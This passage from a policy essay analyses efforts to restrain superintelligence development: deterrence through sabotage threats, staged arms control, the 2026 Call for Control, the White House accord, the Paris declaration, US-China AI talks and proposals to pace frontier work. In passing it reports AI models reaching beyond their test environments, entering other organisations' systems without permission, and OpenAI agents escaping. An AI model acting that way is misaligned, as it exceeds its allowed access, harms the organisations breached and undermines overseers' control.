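Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. The target would have to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and small attacks would warn it that larger ones might follow. If it carried on, other countries would have good evidence of its intentions. But a delay is worth much less if nobody uses it to reach an agreement, and a government that believes its survival is at stake may respond to small attacks by speeding up its project.

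Deterrence could become more dangerous if AI projects were better defended. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race, but warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other secret sabotage, only missile threats would remain. A government would then have to choose between accepting a rival's superintelligence and starting a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise says that stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects.

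There is little sign that the threat is restraining anyone yet. American and Chinese companies are still building more capable systems, and Mazarr finds that neither government seems to expect a sudden, decisive defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger. That may happen, but until it does, MAIM is more useful for predicting what frightened governments might do than for explaining any restraint they show now.

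### Acting earlier or preparing to withstand attack

MIRI would set the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips and their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe both more easily than they can judge a model's ability to do research, and sabotage at that stage would come well before a dangerous system existed. Deterrence would then resemble the draft treaty, with the threat of sabotage supporting limits that inspectors could check. Governments would also be threatening projects with many harmless uses, so they would need a treaty, or at least a shared understanding, to avoid constant disputes.

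Mazarr prefers that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so neither country would have a single moment of overwhelming advantage. He wants the United States to keep up in AI, watch its rivals closely, and protect its data centres by hiding, dispersing and strengthening them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI systems and their supporting industries resilient enough to discourage an attack.

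This could make war less likely, especially if Mazarr is right about the pace of progress. But it conflicts with enforcing a ban. The draft treaty would gather chips into relatively few known places, and the website's version suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each one from an international airport within 12 hours. A country that hid and dispersed its data centres would be safer from a surprise attack, but much harder to stop if it decided to build a superintelligence.

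## Smaller agreements that states have accepted

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of twenty countries asked for stronger oversight of frontier models, six American companies promised the White House to submit to audits, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. No government has accepted the chip limits, research controls and threats of force that a full ban would require. Supporters of a ban disagree about whether these smaller agreements lead towards one or take its place.

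### From hotline to treaty

In the hopeful view, arms control grows in stages. Rivals first set up a way to communicate in a crisis, then agree on common terms and standards, then limit something neither badly needs, and only later restrict what they value most. Governments give up little in the early steps, so they can take them while they still distrust each other. Officials also get to know their counterparts and see which promises they keep.

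The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a version of this in 1962. One side would announce a small concession, carry it out without waiting for an answer, and invite the other to match it. If the other side did, the next concession could be larger. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Ten days later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install the hotline, a direct link between the two governments, and in August they signed the partial test ban.

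The hotline probably did not cause the test ban, since negotiators had been working on a ban for years and the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments. The first limits on long-range missiles took another nine years. Progress can also stop. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examines 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40% have no oversight, and the number of new agreements with independent verification fell from 17 in the 1990s to none in the 2000s. The researchers conclude that strong inspection depends on a political moment when rivals feel very vulnerable to each other but trust each other enough to negotiate. If so, small steps can prepare governments for such a moment but may not bring it about.

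Scher and colleagues also propose stages, but much shorter ones. They suggest steps that different actors could take immediately, before any treaty exists. The coalition led by the United States and China would follow, and its search for chips would take up to two years.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the same institute, proposes that governments build an "off switch", the legal, technical and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI across borders. They could do this before agreeing that a halt is necessary. A president who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% might refuse to stop AI development today but still want the ability to stop it next year.

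The main difficulty with a staged approach to AI is that it would have to move far faster than nuclear diplomacy did. Nine years passed between the hotline and the first missile limits. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, that requirement would fall almost 20,000-fold over the same period. A single H100 chip could then do in about a day and a half what now takes 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft treaty's ban begins.

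### When a small step replaces a large one

A partial agreement can also remove the pressure for a complete one. The 1963 treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and the movement against testing lost much of its support. The superpowers then carried out more than a thousand tests underground. After the 1972 agreement limited missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, both countries fitted more warheads, and their strategic arsenals grew steeply.

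Something similar could happen with AI. A company whose models pass an official test could present its next, more powerful model as responsible work. A government that has set up a dialogue could tell worried voters that it is dealing with the problem, while the companies keep training new models.

This objection is strongest when the larger agreement is achievable. A full test ban was not achievable in 1963, because the two governments could not agree on inspections, so the realistic alternative to a partial ban was probably more testing in the atmosphere. A ban on superintelligence is not achievable now either, because the American president rejects any international scheme to control AI. A small agreement is therefore worth having if it builds something a ban would need, such as a register of chips or a regulator able to stop a training run. An agreement that only improves the signers'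 reputations is much more likely to do harm.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland and Norway led a joint appeal for stronger oversight of frontier models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signers from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain, France, India and Japan were not among the first signers.

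The signers want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

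This is a political statement that creates no legal duties. It leaves the thresholds undefined, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting. To turn the idea into a limit, governments would have to name the abilities that matter, such as how much AI research a model can do unaided, and agree in advance that developers must stop when a model reaches them.

The signers could not impose this on American or Chinese companies directly, but they have more influence than their own AI industries suggest. The Netherlands has ASML, whose chip-making machines depend on optics from the German company Zeiss, and the European Union is a large market. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre urges every country to use this kind of power to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A country that did so would lose access to some of the best models, and the American government might retaliate,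 so it would be much harder for a single country than for a large group.

In 2007 a group of governments, frustrated by vetoes in the existing UN talks, went ahead without the great powers and began separate negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. They agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no single country could block the result, and included campaigners. The resulting convention has been joined by 111 states. Wan and colleagues credit it with making the weapons damaging to a user's reputation, and they recommend the same method for autonomous weapons.

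The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the convention, Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025. Each country that gives up cluster munitions still makes some civilians safer, even if others keep them, but twenty countries that renounced superintelligence would gain little protection if an American or Chinese company built it. A coalition could still write the definitions and train the inspectors that a later treaty would need.

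### The White House accord

Eight days after the Call for Control, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, including a page of signatures, that sets out four layers of control:

- Company staff monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that it does not break into other systems.
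- A separate internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Banks control financial risk in much the same way. The arrangement could catch failures like those several signers had recently disclosed, in which models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission.

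The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signers accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's reading prevails, the accord will have replaced regulation instead of preparing for it.

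The accord does not set a level of danger at which training must stop. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, whose members would be under great pressure to continue. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu, and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A director who took the warning seriously might have to vote to halt the work on which the valuation depended. Congress could turn the accord into a limit on development by setting the level itself, sending the auditors' reports to a regulator with the power to stop a training run, and punishing companies that carried on.

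Mahmood objects that the accord omits autonomous weapons and does not compel anyone to act. He also suspects it may give companies an excuse to cut spending that is losing them money. That seems unlikely, because the accord does not call for anyone to build less.

The accord's name also creates a problem for negotiating a ban on superintelligence. On the day he signed the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the official American term now covers even programs that sort email. Negotiators would first have to explain to Washington that they did not mean all AI.

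### The Paris declaration

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), signed in Paris on 9 November, lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, as did four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero. The American and Chinese governments are not listed, and neither are Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which had signed the White House accord.

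The signers agreed to develop a common way to evaluate frontier models for the risks of misuse and loss of human control. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that others can compare them. These shared standards would also be useful under a ban, because inspectors from different countries would need to agree on what a test result means.

The companies also promised "strict compliance" throughout a model's life with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. In principle, this is the easiest of the 2026 texts to turn into a limit on development, because a model's life includes its training. If an authority required approval for large training runs, the companies would already have promised to comply.

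However, companies already have to obey the law of their own country, so the promise adds something only if they also follow standards from elsewhere. The American government, which has the most authority over OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign. The European Union could test the promise by requiring companies to get approval before training any model they want to sell in Europe. Like the other texts, the declaration is not a treaty, and no court could enforce it as one.

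The declaration's signers present their work as a continuation of earlier efforts, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, which made the promise easy to keep. Still, it was a conditional limit on development, and the White House accord, two years later, has none. The theory of stages would predict that the agreement without a limit would come first.

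### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the sentences each government published about the agreement, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue.

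Beyond those written commitments, the record depends on what each side says happened:

| Meeting | Statement | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments, in writing |
| Washington, September | AI must stay under human control | China's written account |
| Shenzhen, November | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump, without details |
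| Shenzhen, November | AI must always stay under human control | China's account |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary |

Catherine Thorbecke compares the two governments' accounts of Shenzhen in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent's statement would be the most important if both governments had written it down, because it covers all military decisions. In 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a much narrower rule. But Voice of America found no mention of Bessent's rule in any written statement after the talks. Neither government could easily hold the other to it, and each could decide for itself what counts as taking part in a decision.

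In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the written September agreement with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and lower the risk of accidental conflict. She points out that even this agreement is not arms control, because it does not restrain either country's AI development and has no verification or enforcement.

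The channel will be useful only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' escape in July. The channel would work much better if each country required its companies to look for such failures and report them quickly.

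The two governments could then use the channel to work toward a limit on the size of training runs. They would first have to define an incident, and decide whether a model that shows an alarming ability but has not yet done any damage counts as one. Next, they could notify each other before starting large training runs. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every test launch of a long-range missile. Advance notice of training would give each side practice in describing and checking runs, though Daley warns that the records might reveal more than either wants to share. Once both were used to declaring runs above a certain size, they could negotiate a maximum size.

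### Slowing down instead of stopping

Several proposals would slow developers' approach to superintelligence without forbidding it. The most modest came from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, who published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not propose a speed. Like the off switch, these tools would give governments a choice they do not have now.

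Amodei proposed a more detailed plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training. After making a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

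The wait would slow progress more when new models follow each other quickly. If a company produces a much stronger model every six months and the wait adds its full length to that cycle, each generation would take eight or nine months, and progress would slow by a quarter to a third. If AI had taken over most of the research and each generation took only two months, the same wait would slow progress by half or more. The rule would therefore slow development most during the rapid self-improvement that Amodei fears. In practice, a company could use the wait for other work, which would reduce the delay.

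China would not have to agree to this plan, which makes it far easier to begin than a treaty. But each wait would use up part of the American lead. If that lead were six months and China did not slow down, two or three generations would use it up. Amodei argues in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. By that reasoning, once the lead was gone, the United States would have grounds to drop the rule or reach an agreement with Beijing.

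The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published the scenario *AI 2027*, wants such an agreement from the start. Axios' *First look* describes its plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would accept a "verified slowdown", and companies in several countries would improve their systems gradually instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors and a former OpenAI researcher, thinks companies should be open about everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders can check their safety work.

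| Plan | What it asks of rivals | How the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Cooperation on tools for slowing down | It sets no restriction yet |
| Amodei's November plan | Nothing at first | Each wait ends after 60 to 90 days |
| AI Futures Project | A slowdown that others can verify, and openness about methods | Gradually, with superintelligence around 2040 |
| Scher and colleagues | A halt to training above 10²⁴ operations, with limits on chips and research | When researchers know how to build superintelligence safely |

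If American companies revealed their methods, as Kokotajlo proposes, Chinese developers would catch up and the United States would lose much of its advantage. That would bring the two countries closer to the equality that McGuire thinks arms control requires, but few American officials would welcome it. Revealing the methods would also conflict with the draft treaty's limits on publishing such research.

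Rivals would give up less under a slowdown than under a ban. They could keep improving their products, so they would have less reason to cheat at first. But inspectors would find a slowdown harder to check. Under a halt, any large new training run is suspicious, while under a slowdown inspectors have to judge whether a permitted run is making progress too quickly.

The temptation to cheat would also grow. If development stopped at today's level, a violator would have to make several major advances in secret. After ten years of careful progress, every leading developer might be one step away from superintelligence and could reach it soon after breaking the agreement. The plan's supporters could answer that by then researchers would understand control better and inspectors would have a decade of practice. This is plausible, but the plan depends on it. If models became more capable and researchers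 didn't find better ways to control them, the slowdown would only postpone the danger.

### Critics on both sides

Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing that leaders made at the UN in September but said they were not enough. He wants companies to guarantee that a system is safe before developing it and again before releasing it. He would also make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt the most dangerous kinds of development, above all recursive self-improvement. Amodei's waiting period also targets recursive self-improvement, but it ends after a set number of days, whether or not anyone has learned to control the new model. Amodei also proposes giving officials the power to block training, which could correct this if they used it whenever the evidence of safety was inadequate.

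Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He means that established companies are seeking rules that protect them from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones can, and a slower race would save them money. Mahmood reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025. But the plan is for frontier developers, and a government that could block risky training could block Anthropic's. Legislators could meet much of the objection by exempting small companies and letting an independent regulator, not the industry, decide how long each wait lasts.

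Kokotajlo also expects resistance. He told Axios that his group thinks it is right to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. In the meantime, the power to block a training run may be the part of these plans most worth pursuing, because both pacing and a ban require it. Officials could use it occasionally, as Amodei proposes, or a later Congress could direct them to block every run above a fixed size.
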